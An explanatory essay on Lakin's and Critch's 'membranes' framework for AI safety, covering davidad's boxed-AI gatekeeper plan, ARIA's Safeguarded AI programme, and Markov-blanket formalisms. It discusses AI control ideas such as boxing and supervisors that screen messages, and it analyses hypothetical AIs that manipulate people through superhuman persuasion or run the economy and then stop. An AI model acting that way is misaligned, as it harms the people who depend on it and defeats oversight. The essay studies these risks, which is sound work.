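# Chris Lakin on boundaries and membranes as a framework for AI safety

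## Andrew Critch's idea of boundaries and how Chris Lakin took it up

Chris Lakin proposed that a minimal form of AI safety could consist of keeping people's "membranes" intact. A membrane is whatever separates the inside of a living thing from its surroundings. A safe AI in this sense would reach inside a person only through ordinary perception and action, and its makers could apply this standard without first settling what people value.

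Lakin took up the idea of boundaries from Andrew Critch. He made the case for it on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, at first under the name Chipmonk. His sequence *Boundaries (membranes) for AI safety* collects what he considers his best posts on the subject, with eleven entries from 2023 and 2024. He also organised two workshops in 2024.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch set it out in his «Boundaries» sequence, four posts that appeared on the same forum between July and December 2022. Critch defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions, where what happens on one side has little effect on the other except by a few routes. The regions can be in physical space or in something more abstract, such as a computer network. The forum's topic page for the idea, Chipmonk (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, quotes Critch's examples,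 which include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local network and a national border. Critch calls the separation approximate because all of these boundaries let some things through, as when cells take in nutrients or people climb fences.

Critch wanted to use boundaries where AI researchers usually use preferences. He wrote that his goal was to treat boundaries "as more fundamental than preferences", and that he therefore avoided sentences like "the humans prefer that this boundary be respected". Lakin copied this passage into his *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023).

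Protecting a bacterium's membrane requires knowing less about the bacterium than satisfying its preferences does. Somebody trying to satisfy its preferences would first have to decide whether it has any, and then how to infer them from its behaviour, such as whether it swims toward sugar because it wants sugar. Keeping the membrane whole would only require knowing where it is and what ruptures it, such as detergent or a needle. Two observers who disagreed about what the bacterium wants could still agree, using a microscope, on whether its membrane had burst.

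A person's boundary is harder to locate, because the inside worth protecting includes their thoughts. In one of Critch's cases, users may want to correct an AI. He asks that the AI not tamper with the perceptions, actions or thoughts a person uses to decide whether to correct it, and he counts such tampering as crossing a boundary around that person's ability to decide. Because that boundary can't be seen, Critch offered a mathematical definition in October 2022. It is based on Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that, once known, make the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside.

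### Davidad's plan for a boxed AI

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed a specific use for boundaries. In December 2022, davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* sketched a way to get useful work out of a very capable AI without letting it act freely.

The work begins with a world model. AI services use scientific data to propose formal descriptions of how the relevant parts of the world behave, and people review the proposals much as programmers review each other's code. The model includes a range of possible sets of probabilities, and any guarantee has to hold for all of them. Other AI services then help people write the specification, which states what they want and what they refuse to allow in the formal language of the model.

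Planning starts only after that. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, searches for policies that do well inside the model, while a simulator searches for ways each policy could fail. AI can speed up the simulator's search, but the correctness of the result does not depend on that AI. Human representatives compare the resulting policy with how the world would go otherwise and decide whether to deploy it. In August 2023 davidad described the plan more simply, in a passage that Lakin added to the compilation, as keeping the superintelligent system in a box and extracting only plans that solve a bounded task over a finite time and verifiably meet the safety criteria.

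A proof that a plan meets its specification doesn't make the plan safe if the specification permits a catastrophe. For the specification, davidad relies on a conjecture he named the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions). The conjecture is that there is a set of features of possible futures, simple enough for people to understand, such that humanity very probably avoids existential catastrophe if all the features stay near zero, and such that existing or reachable technology can, with high probability, hold them at zero. Each feature is in effect a prohibition, and zero means that nothing has broken it. For an initial period after deployment, while the AI builds large-scale infrastructure, davidad would score only the difference that the AI's own actions make.

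The two properties are hard to combine, because a short, lax list is easy to keep but may not prevent disaster, while a long or strict one may leave no permissible plan. Davidad thought boundaries might fall between these extremes. He was optimistic mainly because Critch and the researcher Scott Garrabrant had recently made progress toward formalising them. In a comment of January 2023 he named defending "the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favourite target for a first powerful AI. He found it far less ambitious than "human values", and less of an evasion than corrigibility, meaning an AI's acceptance of correction from its makers. He also hoped that a rule about boundaries would keep its meaning even if the AI came to describe the world in concepts foreign to humans.

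Davidad accepted that such a modest target would leave out some harms. An AI under these rules would probably do nothing about cancer, which grows inside a person's boundary, but violence and pandemics come from outside and would count as violations. Lakin wrote up this use of the idea in May 2023, in *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*. Davidad replied that the post described "my current best hope for deontic sufficiency" well, and that he would welcome anything better.

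### What became of the plan

The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) soon made Davidad director of a programme called Safeguarded AI, with £59 million in funding. In March 2024 he added a note to the 2022 post saying that the programme's thesis had largely superseded it, though he still considered Safeguarded AI to be an open agency architecture.

The thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), keeps the order of model, specification and proof, and he calls the whole workflow a "gatekeeper". An AI system produces a proof that it is safe enough in the modelled environment, a small and separately verified program checks the proof, and the system goes into use only if it passes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (May 2024), a paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, presented a family of research agendas that share these three parts: a world model, a formal safety specification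 and a verifier.

The thesis has a sample specification. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

$$P_{\omega}\big[\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}_v(\text{AI},\omega)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{Harmed}_v(\text{nothing},\omega)\big] < 10^{-4}$$

Here $v$ ranges over people and $\omega$ over everything the model leaves uncertain. The probability that someone comes to harm under the AI controller, but would not have if the AI had done nothing, must stay below one in ten thousand. Dalrymple does not propose defining "Harmed" as a boundary violation, although it could be defined that way. He wants stakeholders to work out specifications for particular applications, such as electricity grids or clinical trials, and boundaries in Critch's sense do not appear in the thesis. Lakin was still trying to understand what davidad wanted. On 6 February 2024, the month in which ARIA published the first version of the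 thesis, he opened a dialogue with davidad, *what does davidad want from "boundaries"?* (2024), by asking whether the goal was "just to formalize a moral thing".

There is one link between boundaries and the mathematics that ARIA funds. A researcher who attended the second of Lakin's workshops wrote in the Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) that it had convinced them that mathematician David Jaz Myers's "double categorical systems theory" is a natural way to talk about boundaries. The theory is a framework for describing how systems combine into larger ones. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Myers's work on it as active. This is weak evidence of interest in boundaries as prohibitions, because the framework is just as useful for modelling a power grid.

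In August 2025 the programme still centred on the box. The mathematician John Baez, who had decided not to join, reported in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) that 50 category theorists and software engineers were gathering in Bristol to work on it. He explained that davidad was designing the box and leaving open how the AI inside would work. By 28 November 2025, when ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) took place, the plan had changed. Davidad said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had planned a competition to give one team £18 million to develop the machine-learning side of the workflow. He now expected many of those capabilities to arrive without ARIA's help, so he cancelled the competition and put the effort into the mathematical toolkit.

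Davidad has since become the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann directs it. In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that the programme turned to making society more resilient because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It is pursuing this by proving software correct, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview lists eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites further proposals on a rolling basis for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The programme ends in late 2027.

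Ammann still uses the comparison with doing nothing as an example of a specification, and like her predecessor she doesn't use Critch's boundaries. The reasons for the pivot, faster AI progress and dimmer prospects for agreement, are not evidence for or against boundaries. But because of the pivot, the project that seemed best placed to test the deontic sufficiency hypothesis will no longer do so.

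### Lakin's compilation post

When Lakin published his compilation on 3 May 2023, davidad's architecture was less than five months old and the relevant writing was scattered across posts, comments and tweets. Lakin tried to list every post he could find that connected boundaries with AI safety, and he kept adding to the list into 2024. Most of the text is excerpts, with davidad and Critch taking up the largest share.

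Lakin took Cartesian frames from Garrabrant. This 2020 formalism starts from the set of all possible worlds and adds the point of view of an agent that makes choices. Critch had already noted that his own formalism resembles a Cartesian frame extended over time, except that he splits Garrabrant's "agent" into a boundary and what lies inside it, which he calls the viscera.

Mark Miller, a senior fellow at the Foresight Institute, came to the list from computer security. In his object-capability model, a program can read or change a resource only if it holds the specific permission to do so. Lakin understands Miller to think that the danger from AI comes largely from gross imbalances of power and has little to do with artificial intelligence itself, and that safety comes from good security, since threats will always exist.

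John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asked whether boundaries arise by default in complex systems or only under pressure from training or natural selection. He also asked why living things are so modular, whether we should expect the same of other agents, and what creating or maintaining a boundary requires thermodynamically.

Miller contributed an engineering practice with a long record, Garrabrant a piece of mathematics, and Wentworth a list of open questions. Together these do not form a theory. Lakin's working assumption is that they all describe one concept, which is reasonable for a reading list.

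Lakin's own addition to the compilation is only a few lines long. He divides an agent's boundary into what only that agent can observe, such as its subjective experience, and what only that agent can control, such as its actions. He compares the first to permission to read a file and the second to permission to write to it. The two ways to violate a person's boundary are then to read their mind and to take control of their hand. Critch divides the boundary slightly differently, into the part that carries perceptions in and the part that carries actions out. Lakin's division is based on who has the right to observe or control something, so it includes privacy from the start. Lakin also wondered whether boundaries might be a clearer way to think about whatever "corrigibility" refers to.

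### From "boundaries" to "membranes"

Lakin had created a LessWrong tag for the subject in April 2023 called "«Boundaries»", with Critch's angle quotes. In the comments under the compilation, a moderator asked whether the marks referred to one particular definition, and suggested "Boundaries" or "Boundaries [technical]" if the tag was meant to cover all technical uses of the term. Lakin said he used the marks to exclude the everyday meaning, as in "you crossed my boundaries, you're so mean". The moderator replied that a second tag would make sense only if some people wrote about boundaries in a notably different technical sense, and guessed that anyone who tried would end up close to Critch's. Lakin renamed the tag, which is now "Boundaries / Membranes [technical]" and covers about fifty posts, the latest from December 2025.

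The word "membranes" in that name dates from the end of May 2023, when Lakin, writing as "we", argued for it in *“Membranes” is better terminology than “boundaries” alone* (2023). When he explained the idea, people kept thinking of boundaries in the everyday sense of a person's rules about how others may treat them, which being yelled at can cross. Lakin regards such rules as preferences, whereas a membrane is supposed to exist regardless of what anyone prefers. He admitted that the same confusion had held up his own understanding for an entire December.

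A commenter under the post, evidently Lakin, explains why the distinction matters. If people could draw their membranes wherever they liked, one person could draw theirs around somebody else and shoot anyone who tried to talk to that person.

"Boundary" can also mean a line on a map. Lakin wanted to distinguish such lines from boundaries that something actively maintains, as a bacterium maintains its membrane or a country's army defends its territory. He conceded that "membrane" also has a drawback, because it does not readily suggest anything nonphysical.

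Critch considered calling his sequence "membranes" but decided against it, partly because he wanted the association with social norms. A commenter who is evidently Critch defends that choice in a reply under Lakin's post. He argues that LessWrong's readers pay too little attention to how often social norms concern boundaries. He also thinks the conflation "social norms are boundaries" is worth correcting in public, because norms are often about when and how to cross a boundary, and when not to.

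The disagreement goes a little beyond vocabulary. In a footnote, Lakin says he takes membranes to be inherently autopoietic, meaning that the system they enclose produces and maintains them. Critch's definition requires only approximate causal separation, and his second post applies the idea quite freely to social life. One of his examples there is work/life balance, and Lakin could not tell where its membrane would be.

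## Would keeping membranes intact keep people safe?

In his May 2023 post, also titled *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, Lakin writes that the first very powerful AI would ideally share all of humanity's considered values. He expects that to be very hard, and thinks it may be easier to remove the risk of extinction first and finish alignment later. The first AI would then need only a "minimum viable product" (MVP) of morality, with just enough ethics to keep people safe.

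He looks for that part in boundaries because they seem to explain why many acts are wrong when that is otherwise hard to explain, and because it seems possible to write them down as an algorithm. His fuller statement, *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (January 2024), gives examples. A bacterium survives only if its membrane does, a nation stays sovereign only if nobody invades it, and a mind keeps its integrity only if it can resist manipulation. Lakin can describe both killing and manipulation, which look like very different wrongs, as getting inside a person by some route other than the person's own perception and choice.

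As with the bacterium, protecting people this way would not require knowing what they want. Lakin hopes that people could agree on a minimal membrane for each moral patient (a being whose interests count morally). Lakin also hopes that engineers could protect critical computers similarly, by giving encryption keys only to the programs that need access.

Lakin's examples don't fully support defining safety by membranes. A bacterium dies when its membrane bursts, so it needs an intact membrane to survive. But the definition also requires that a creature with an intact membrane be mostly safe, and a bacterium with a perfect membrane will still starve in a dish without food. Lakin thinks the absence of piercing captures "a good chunk" of safety, leaves the rest to future work, and asks readers for examples of harm without piercing. He also promises only safety, so people with intact membranes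 may still fail to get what they want from the world.

### What davidad agreed to

In the February 2024 dialogue, Lakin, still posting as Chipmonk, put four claims to davidad, who accepted them all. The first was that the boundaries that matter are those around moral patients, mainly humans. The second was that locating and protecting these boundaries would achieve much of what "safety" ought to mean, and the third was that this might be feasible. The fourth was that it would not be enough, and that somebody would have to specify clean water, clean air and a short list of other needs separately. Davidad had already asked for such additions in January, in a comment under Lakin's post.

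Davidad wanted to use boundaries to formalise prohibitions on harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He took this division from the philosopher Garrett Cullity. Lakin could see how boundaries helped with harm and autonomy, but asked for an example involving cooperation. Davidad suggested using boundaries to pick out the humans in a world model and then treating them as players in a cooperative game, even if the AI understood their inner workings so well that it would more naturally see them as "NPCs", the scripted characters in a video game. He said he had not thought much about it.

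Lakin replied that he had had similar thoughts. He wrote that other agents are sovereign from your perspective only to the extent that you lack information about their internal state. If you have a detailed brain scan of someone and can simulate it, "the boundaries abstraction falls apart". This is a drawback in a safety standard, because the AI systems most in need of restraint are also the most likely to have such a detailed model of a person.

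Davidad's other example was surgery. A patient may agree to let a surgeon cut out a tumour, but an AI that protected boundaries too zealously would stop the surgeon from cutting the patient's skin. To allow the operation, the AI would need what Critch calls boundary protocols, which are roughly rules for when and how one agent may cross another's boundary. Davidad thought these would be strictly better than boundaries alone if they worked, but he didn't see how to develop the mathematics.

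Lakin's claim, repeated in the dialogue, is that preserving an agent's boundary seems to be necessary for its safety. The surgeon's case is a problem for this claim because cutting the patient makes them safer. Vaccines, which Lakin lists elsewhere as a way to strengthen a membrane, also usually require piercing the skin with a needle. Lakin accepts that consent removes the conflict in the surgeon's case, but also that it does not always cancel a violation. Relying on consent also brings back some of the difficulty that boundaries were supposed to avoid. An AI would not have to work out everything the patient wants, but it would have to tell whether the patient agreed freely or under pressure.

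### The night watchman

The two men differ over what an AI should do about boundaries. In August 2022, a few months before he published the Open Agency Architecture, davidad proposed a "night watchman" AI in tweets that Lakin quotes in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*. The watchman would be powerful enough to keep order over the whole world, but would only guarantee its citizens, human or AI, a baseline of security. Everyone else could then have their own AI, because the watchman would prevent these AIs from going to war. davidad acknowledged the drawback that everything depends on the watchman never failing.

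In his description of its goal, the watchman's score is that of the worst-off citizen, counting both boundary violations and any shortfall in basic access to natural resources. The best possible score is zero. Making people happier doesn't raise the score, and making millions comfortable can't offset one murder. Oddly, after one person has suffered something terrible and irreversible, lesser violations against everyone else no longer change the score.

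In a single sentence of the May 2023 post, Lakin rejected the idea of tasking an AI with minimising violations. He gave no reason but promised an alternative. An exchange of comments suggests why he rejected it. A commenter had pointed out that killing Hitler in 1940 would have violated Hitler's boundaries but would still have been right by most people's standards. Lakin wondered whether the theory therefore needed a rule to minimise net violations, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total consequences. An AI with that goal might violate some people's boundaries whenever it calculated that this would prevent more violations elsewhere.

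As another commenter told Lakin, libertarian philosophers have already had this argument. Davidad's phrase comes from Robert Nozick, who defended a "night-watchman state" in 1974. Nozick distinguished the goal of minimizing rights violations from a constraint against violating rights oneself, even to prevent more violations. Davidad's watchman has the goal, while his later plan for a boxed AI is closer to the constraint because it scores only the difference that the AI's own actions make. The watchman idea was still under discussion in July 2025, when Lakin linked the dialogue in a comment on Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*.

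*Protecting agent boundaries*, which Lakin published in January 2024, is the most likely candidate for the alternative he had promised, though he does not say so. He gives the example of someone stabbing a cat with a sword, which requires a sword, a collision between sword and cat, and a cat too weak or slow to protect itself. Removing any one of these prevents the stabbing. Societies therefore restrict access to weapons, keep dangerous things away from people through traffic lights, witness protection and the threat of punishment, and help people defend themselves with vaccines and encryption.

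On AI, Lakin skips restricting threats and preventing collisions, which he considers obvious, and focuses on self-defence. People might have AI assistants that filter out manipulative messages, check contracts, negotiate for them or, if nanotechnology works out, shield them physically. Many assistants would protect their own owners, whereas davidad had imagined one guardian. This is only a partial alternative, because Lakin uses the verb "minimize" for both of the defences he skips and offers no rule for an AI that can save one person's membrane only by piercing another's.

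A commenter asked Lakin what counts as a threat or a dangerous collision in general, and he was not sure how to define either. The commenter also worried that people would use their new defences to attack, as they have with nearly all weapons. Lakin shared the worry. He thought encryption was an exception, since encrypting a message does not help anyone break into a computer, but he could not say whether any physical defence was like that. He thought physical defence has the advantage when a large enough part of society coordinates. The commenter replied that even a block of impenetrable matter protects its contents only up to some impact energy, and that only mutual deterrence seemed likely to last.

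### Seven test cases

A commenter on the January post about agent membranes asked what "piercing" meant and listed seven situations. In the definition Davidad gave in reply, a boundary is part of a simplified causal model of the world, not a division of physical space. In this model, the outside affects a person only through certain channels, such as the senses. Piercing the boundary means making this model's predictions worse relative to those of the best model that has the same variables but lets anything outside affect anything inside.

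Davidad put this in words. In symbols, with $L$ for prediction error, an act $a$ pierces the boundary if

$$L_{\text{sealed}}(a)-L_{\text{open}}(a)\;>\;L_{\text{sealed}}(0)-L_{\text{open}}(0)$$

where "sealed" is the model with only the usual channels, "open" is the model without that restriction, and $0$ means that the act does not take place. The subtraction removes ordinary unpredictability. If a woman changes her mind about lunch, both models may fail to see it coming. If someone stabs her, the sealed model goes wrong, because it has no route from blades to organs, and the open model does not.

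| Case | Davidad's verdict | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speech distracts someone | Probably not a piercing | It arrives through the senses; only damaging sounds or extreme stimuli would pierce |
| Someone destroys all of a person's food sources | Almost surely not | Separate goals must cover food and water |
| Someone withholds a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Omitting a helpful act has no counterfactual impact |
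| Someone encloses a house in concrete with a person inside | Probably | The model assumes that people can walk to nearby streets |
| Someone gives a person free food they would have bought anyway | Probably not | The person has the usual control over accepting it |
| Someone offers a bad trade, knowing that an ad will make the person accept | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency without corrupting it |
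| The person offering the trade also shows the ad | Maybe | It depends on whether the ad works like normal human influence |

Neither the concrete nor the loss of food touches the victim's body, and both can kill, but davidad counts only the concrete as a violation. This is presumably because a decent model of a human being includes hunger and predicts starvation quite well, but does not predict that people will be walled in. The definition is therefore more sensitive to unusual interference than to harm. Davidad adds that if the person is already effectively a prisoner, more concrete makes no difference to the prediction, so by this measure a prisoner has less boundary left to violate.

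Whether the AI should provide the cure also depends on its job. If its only duty is to avoid piercing anyone's membrane, it may let an infectious disease take its course. A night watchman AI would have to act, because davidad wants it to keep people's boundaries intact and the germs come from outside.

Lakin replied to the cases of distraction, food and concrete. He wrote that he no longer wanted to regard piercing as necessarily objective, and that he cared more about who should do what to prevent the outcome. He thinks that in most everyday cases a distracted person should become less distractible rather than blame the speaker, but that society reasonably blames someone who blows an airhorn in another person's ear. Destroying food might count as piercing if the membrane includes property, although someone pointed out that the food usually belongs to a farmer. Whether the concrete case counts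 depends on how much of the law the membrane includes.

This is a large concession, because part of the appeal of membranes was that two people who disagreed about everything else could both see whether one had burst. If membranes extend as far as property law, someone first has to choose the law. Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing treated this as an advantage in a comment on the February dialogue, suggesting that if some boundaries are matters of choice, an AI could enforce those that existing law protects. He guessed that boundaries nobody has to choose might be enough for preserving life, but he had doubts even there. He asked when a fetus gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia always violates a boundary, and how much alcohol you can serve someone before you violate theirs.

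The original examples have the same problem. Someone in the thread asked whether a virus violates a cell's boundary, since cells generally let viruses in, much as they let in nutrients. It is hard to distinguish the two without mentioning what is good for the cell. Davidad's definition might distinguish them if a model of normal cell life predicts digestion but not a viral takeover, but the definition would then rely on a prior judgement about what is normal.

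A boundary defined by normal human influence would allow existing advertising, which davidad called "already pretty bad". He called this a weak point of the whole concept and said that psychological harm, including superhuman persuasion, needs additional criteria. One option was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all. AI supervisors of human-level ability, running in isolation, would reject any proposed action that they could read as a meaningful message. Another option was a formal criterion for deception. This would require modelling people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which davidad admitted is not entirely accurate science.

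A commenter doubted that anyone would accept the ban, because states and advertisers profit from AI that influences people. The concession also matters for Lakin's case, because he had written in January that people whose mental boundary is intact are not manipulated. If nobody can say where that boundary is without referring to how people already influence each other, then membranes explain what is wrong with stabbing much better than what is wrong with manipulation, even though explaining manipulation was supposed to be half of their appeal.

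### Whether any definition could work

Generalising from cases like these, one commenter suspected that for any given definition of a membrane, it would be easy to find ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing it, or to show that people could not all have such membranes at once. Defining a person's membrane as their whole state would rule out such torture, but then everyone would pierce everyone else's membrane all day, and the only remaining question would be which piercings people had implicitly agreed to. The commenter concluded that no reasonably precise definition could both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety.

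A defender replied that this was probably true of most definitions, but that nobody had shown it was true of all of them. They saw membranes as one necessary part of a larger formula that would also weigh many possible membranes against each other, including those of families and friendships. Another comment offered a conjecture for someone to prove, that rules which refer only to the membrane, and never to what is inside it, will almost always be so loose that an enemy can damage the inside or so strict that the rules themselves damage it.

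The defender is right that a suspicion is not a proof, but davidad's example of destroyed food already illustrates the loose side of the dilemma, and the surgeon illustrates the strict side. Davidad responds by no longer relying on membranes alone to guarantee safety, and by adding food, water, air and protection from persuasion. That seems to me like sensible engineering, but each addition requires a judgement about what people need, and Lakin had hoped to make very few such judgements.

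### Cederborg's Steve

In a comment on the January post, Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals would be dangerous to give an AI even if it pursued them as intended, described a case that involves no physical contact. Bob wants to hurt Steve, so he has an AI create minds that Steve would care about and make them suffer. He never tells Steve. Bob remembers enough about Steve to choose the minds, so the AI takes no information from inside Steve's membrane, and nothing Steve does or experiences changes.

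One fairly good reply to this case is that the suffering minds would presumably be moral patients with membranes of their own, so an AI that respected everyone's membranes could not attack them directly. It is also debatable whether Steve himself has been harmed. Another commenter suggested that killing someone's family would harm that person without piercing their membrane. Lakin's answer, which few readers will find reassuring, was that it would probably hurt most people emotionally, but that this depends on their interpretations and beliefs, which are in principle flexible.

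Cederborg expected such patches, and his main argument does not depend on the example. He argues that an AI cleverer than people will find ways to hurt Steve that no person has thought of, so closing every hole people can find gives Steve little protection. He compares this to keeping a clever AI in a box by patching the box. He is concerned about an AI that takes its goals from humanity as a whole, as in coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Cederborg argues that a few fanatics who believe heretics deserve torture could dominate one version of this proposal.

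In *A necessary Membrane formalism feature*, posted in September 2024 with a grant through Lakin, Cederborg argues that any adequate formalism would, in this situation, have to extend Steve's membrane to the decision about which preferences concerning Steve the AI adopts. The membrane cannot extend to everything Steve cares about, because people's membranes would then contradict each other if, for example, they wanted an AI to treat the same historical monument differently. Cederborg does not say how to build such a membrane, and he stresses that the feature is necessary but not sufficient. Designers can use it to reject proposals that clearly lack it.

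Cederborg's argument is strong when applied to a powerful AI that already wants to hurt someone, and he limits it to that case. He thinks membranes might still help against other dangers. His remedy, though, uses "membrane" in a very different sense from a bacterium's membrane. A membrane around the choice of an AI's goals is a rule about who gets a say in them, and one could adopt that rule without mentioning membranes.

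### An AI that runs the economy and then stops

The commenter who brought up Hitler also described a case without an attack. An AI automates the whole economy and waits until people have forgotten how to run it. Then it stops maintaining the machines, and people die because they can't support themselves. The AI has touched nobody, and the commenter called this an evil betrayal that nonetheless respects human boundaries.

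Lakin tentatively answered that a promise gives the other person a piece of oneself. If Alice promises Bob something and Bob plans his life around it, she steals from him when she breaks her word. An AI that agreed to support humanity and then broke that agreement would be stealing in the same way. This argument applies only if there was an agreement, and an AI that took over the economy by being cheaper than everyone else might never have made one.

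Davidad's treatment of omissions doesn't obviously help either, since he holds that failing to do good is not a counterfactual impact. The effect of stopping depends heavily on what it is compared with. It changes nothing compared with an AI that had already taken over and did nothing from that day on, but it kills nearly everyone compared with a world in which the AI had never acted, because people would have kept their farms and skills. The sample specification in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme compares the AI's conduct with its having done nothing. If that means nothing from the start, the specification would catch this case without referring to membranes.

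The commenter who recommended the libertarian literature also pointed Lakin to republican political philosophy, which distinguishes between interfering with people and dominating them. A slave whose kind master never gives orders suffers no interference but is still dominated, because the master could interfere at any time. People who depended on the AI in this example would be in the same position while it kept the machines running. If domination is itself a wrong, they would be wronged well before the AI stopped running them, while every membrane was intact and everyone had enough to eat.

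## Can a boundary be defined as a Markov blanket?

Designers can make an AI leave people's membranes intact only if they can define a membrane. The definition Lakin adopted, from Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), uses only probability and causation. Critch suspected one could prove a theorem that colonies of living things tend to develop norms of respecting boundaries, but he labelled this speculation.

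### Critch's definition

Critch treats the world as a Markov chain, so its next state depends only on its present one. He splits the world's state at each time $t$ into the viscera $V$, the environment $E$ and the two parts of the boundary between them. The viscera mostly control the active part $A$ (actions), and the environment mostly controls the passive part $P$ (perceptions). Together, the four parts must cover the whole state without overlapping, but they need not be separate regions of space.

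From one time step to the next, the environment must not directly affect the viscera or the active boundary, and the viscera must not directly affect the environment or the passive boundary. For example, light has to reach a person's eyes before it can affect their brain, and a thought has to become speech or movement before it can change anything outside the person.

No real organism manages this perfectly, so Critch measures how much gets past the boundary. His measure is conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y\mid Z)$, which is how much learning $Y$ tells you about $X$ if you already know $Z$. There is one quantity for each direction:

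$$\text{Infiltration}=\operatorname{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfiltration}=\operatorname{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((E_{t+1},P_{t+1});\,V_t \mid E_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

"Agg" stands for a way of combining the values over time, such as the average or the maximum. Infiltration is zero if someone who knows a person's viscera, actions and perceptions could not better predict the person's next inner state and action by also observing the environment. (Davidad's definition of piercing compares a similar gap between two predictors with and without a particular act.) Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction, and an example is reading a person's mind without waiting for them to speak. If both are zero, the boundary is a perfect Markov blanket with separate channels in and out. Critch calls the realistic case an "approximate directed Markov blanket".

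Critch adds that a living system makes decisions that maintain its boundary, because a thermos flask also keeps its inside fairly separate from its outside. He represents these decisions by a decision rule, which takes $V$, $A$ and $P$ and gives probabilities for the next $V$ and $A$. The rule doesn't take $E$ as an input, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. The system survives, in this sense, as long as the same rule continues to describe it well, regardless of how wise the system's decisions are.

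The decision rule also lets Critch distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. In his example, two single-celled organisms named Alex and Bailey open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex opens up in a way that leaves Bailey's decision rule working, and Bailey then decides to open up too, the exchange crosses a boundary without violating it.

Garrabrant called the post his favourite reading on LessWrong in a year, but he doubted the split between $A$ and $P$ because some parts of a boundary seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. Skin might be an example, since it both sweats and feels. Critch suggested assigning each small feature of the boundary to whichever side controls more of it, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. Garrabrant agreed this would produce a split by definition, but he wasn't sure the two halves would be natural categories.

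### Lakin's version

Most of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) explains Critch's definition in simpler terms. Lakin draws a person, their boundary and their environment as three parallel Markov chains with arrows between them. He uses a single boundary variable $B$ where Critch uses $A$ and $P$, and acknowledges that a more thorough version would split $B$ in two.

The simplification matters more than Lakin suggests. In Critch's version, someone who grabs your arm and moves it is acting directly on $A$, which counts as infiltration. In Lakin's diagram, the arm is part of $B$, which the environment is allowed to influence. Taking control of somebody's hand was one of Lakin's two examples of a violation, but in his diagram it looks the same as shining a light in their eyes.

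Lakin also gives a definition that Critch does not: "Boundary violations are infiltration across human Markov blankets." Taken literally, this removes Critch's distinction between crossing a boundary and violating it, so a surgeon whose patient has consented counts as a violator. It also leaves out Lakin's other example, mind-reading, which is exfiltration. In *Agent membranes and causal distance*, Lakin (2024) still says only that tracking exfiltration may be useful, and that other information-theoretic measures probably are too.

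Lakin's second addition is that agents work to reduce leakage. He calls this "de-embedding", meaning minimising infiltration in response to potential threats. For example, he would like to be bulletproof and have a perfect immune system, and he expects people to take evasive action if they suspect others can predict them too well. A commenter was unsure that the idea is well defined for physical agents, which have to exchange work and waste heat with their surroundings across the membrane.

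### A worked example

Neither Critch nor Lakin calculates an infiltration, so this example is invented. Let $V$, $A$, $P$ and $E$ each be a single bit. At every step, $E_t$ is an independent fair coin toss, $P_{t+1}$ copies $E_t$, and $A_{t+1}$ copies $V_t$.

Suppose first that $V_{t+1}$ copies $P_t$. Anyone who knows $P_t$ then knows $V_{t+1}$ exactly, and looking at the coin adds nothing, so infiltration is 0. Now suppose that with probability 0.1 $V_{t+1}$ copies $E_t$ instead. Somebody who knows only $P_t$ will still predict $V_{t+1}$ correctly 95% of the time, because the coin agrees with $P_t$ in half of the cases anyway. Seeing the coin as well removes all uncertainty when it agrees with $P_t$ and leaves a 10% chance of a switch when it doesn't. With $H(p)$ for the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability $p$, infiltration at each step is

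$$H(0.05)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(0.1)\approx 0.286-0.234=0.052 \text{ bits}.$$

This number measures leakage, not harm. The calculation is the same for sunshine warming someone's blood and for a nerve agent. A lie scores 0 if it enters through the victim's ears and they believe it in the ordinary way, even if they then sign away their house.

Infiltration also understates the effect of rare events. Suppose that $E_t$ is 1 only once in a thousand steps, and that $V_{t+1}$ copies it every time. The environment controls the viscera completely, but infiltration is only $H(0.001)$, or about 0.011 bits, roughly a fifth of the score for the minor leak above. Taking the maximum over time doesn't help, because the value is the same at every step. If $E_t$ is always 0, infiltration is exactly 0, because a constant carries no information.

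In the summer of 2024, the LessWrong user Dalcy made a more general version of this criticism. Critch's measure depends on a probability distribution over histories of the world, which somebody has to choose. Dalcy's example was a glider, a stable moving pattern in an artificial world called Lenia. If the histories contain only the drifting glider, many arbitrary ways of dividing up the world will have low infiltration, because nothing happens that could show they are arbitrary. Adding bullets and other patterns probably rules out these accidental boundaries, but the result then depends on which ones are added.

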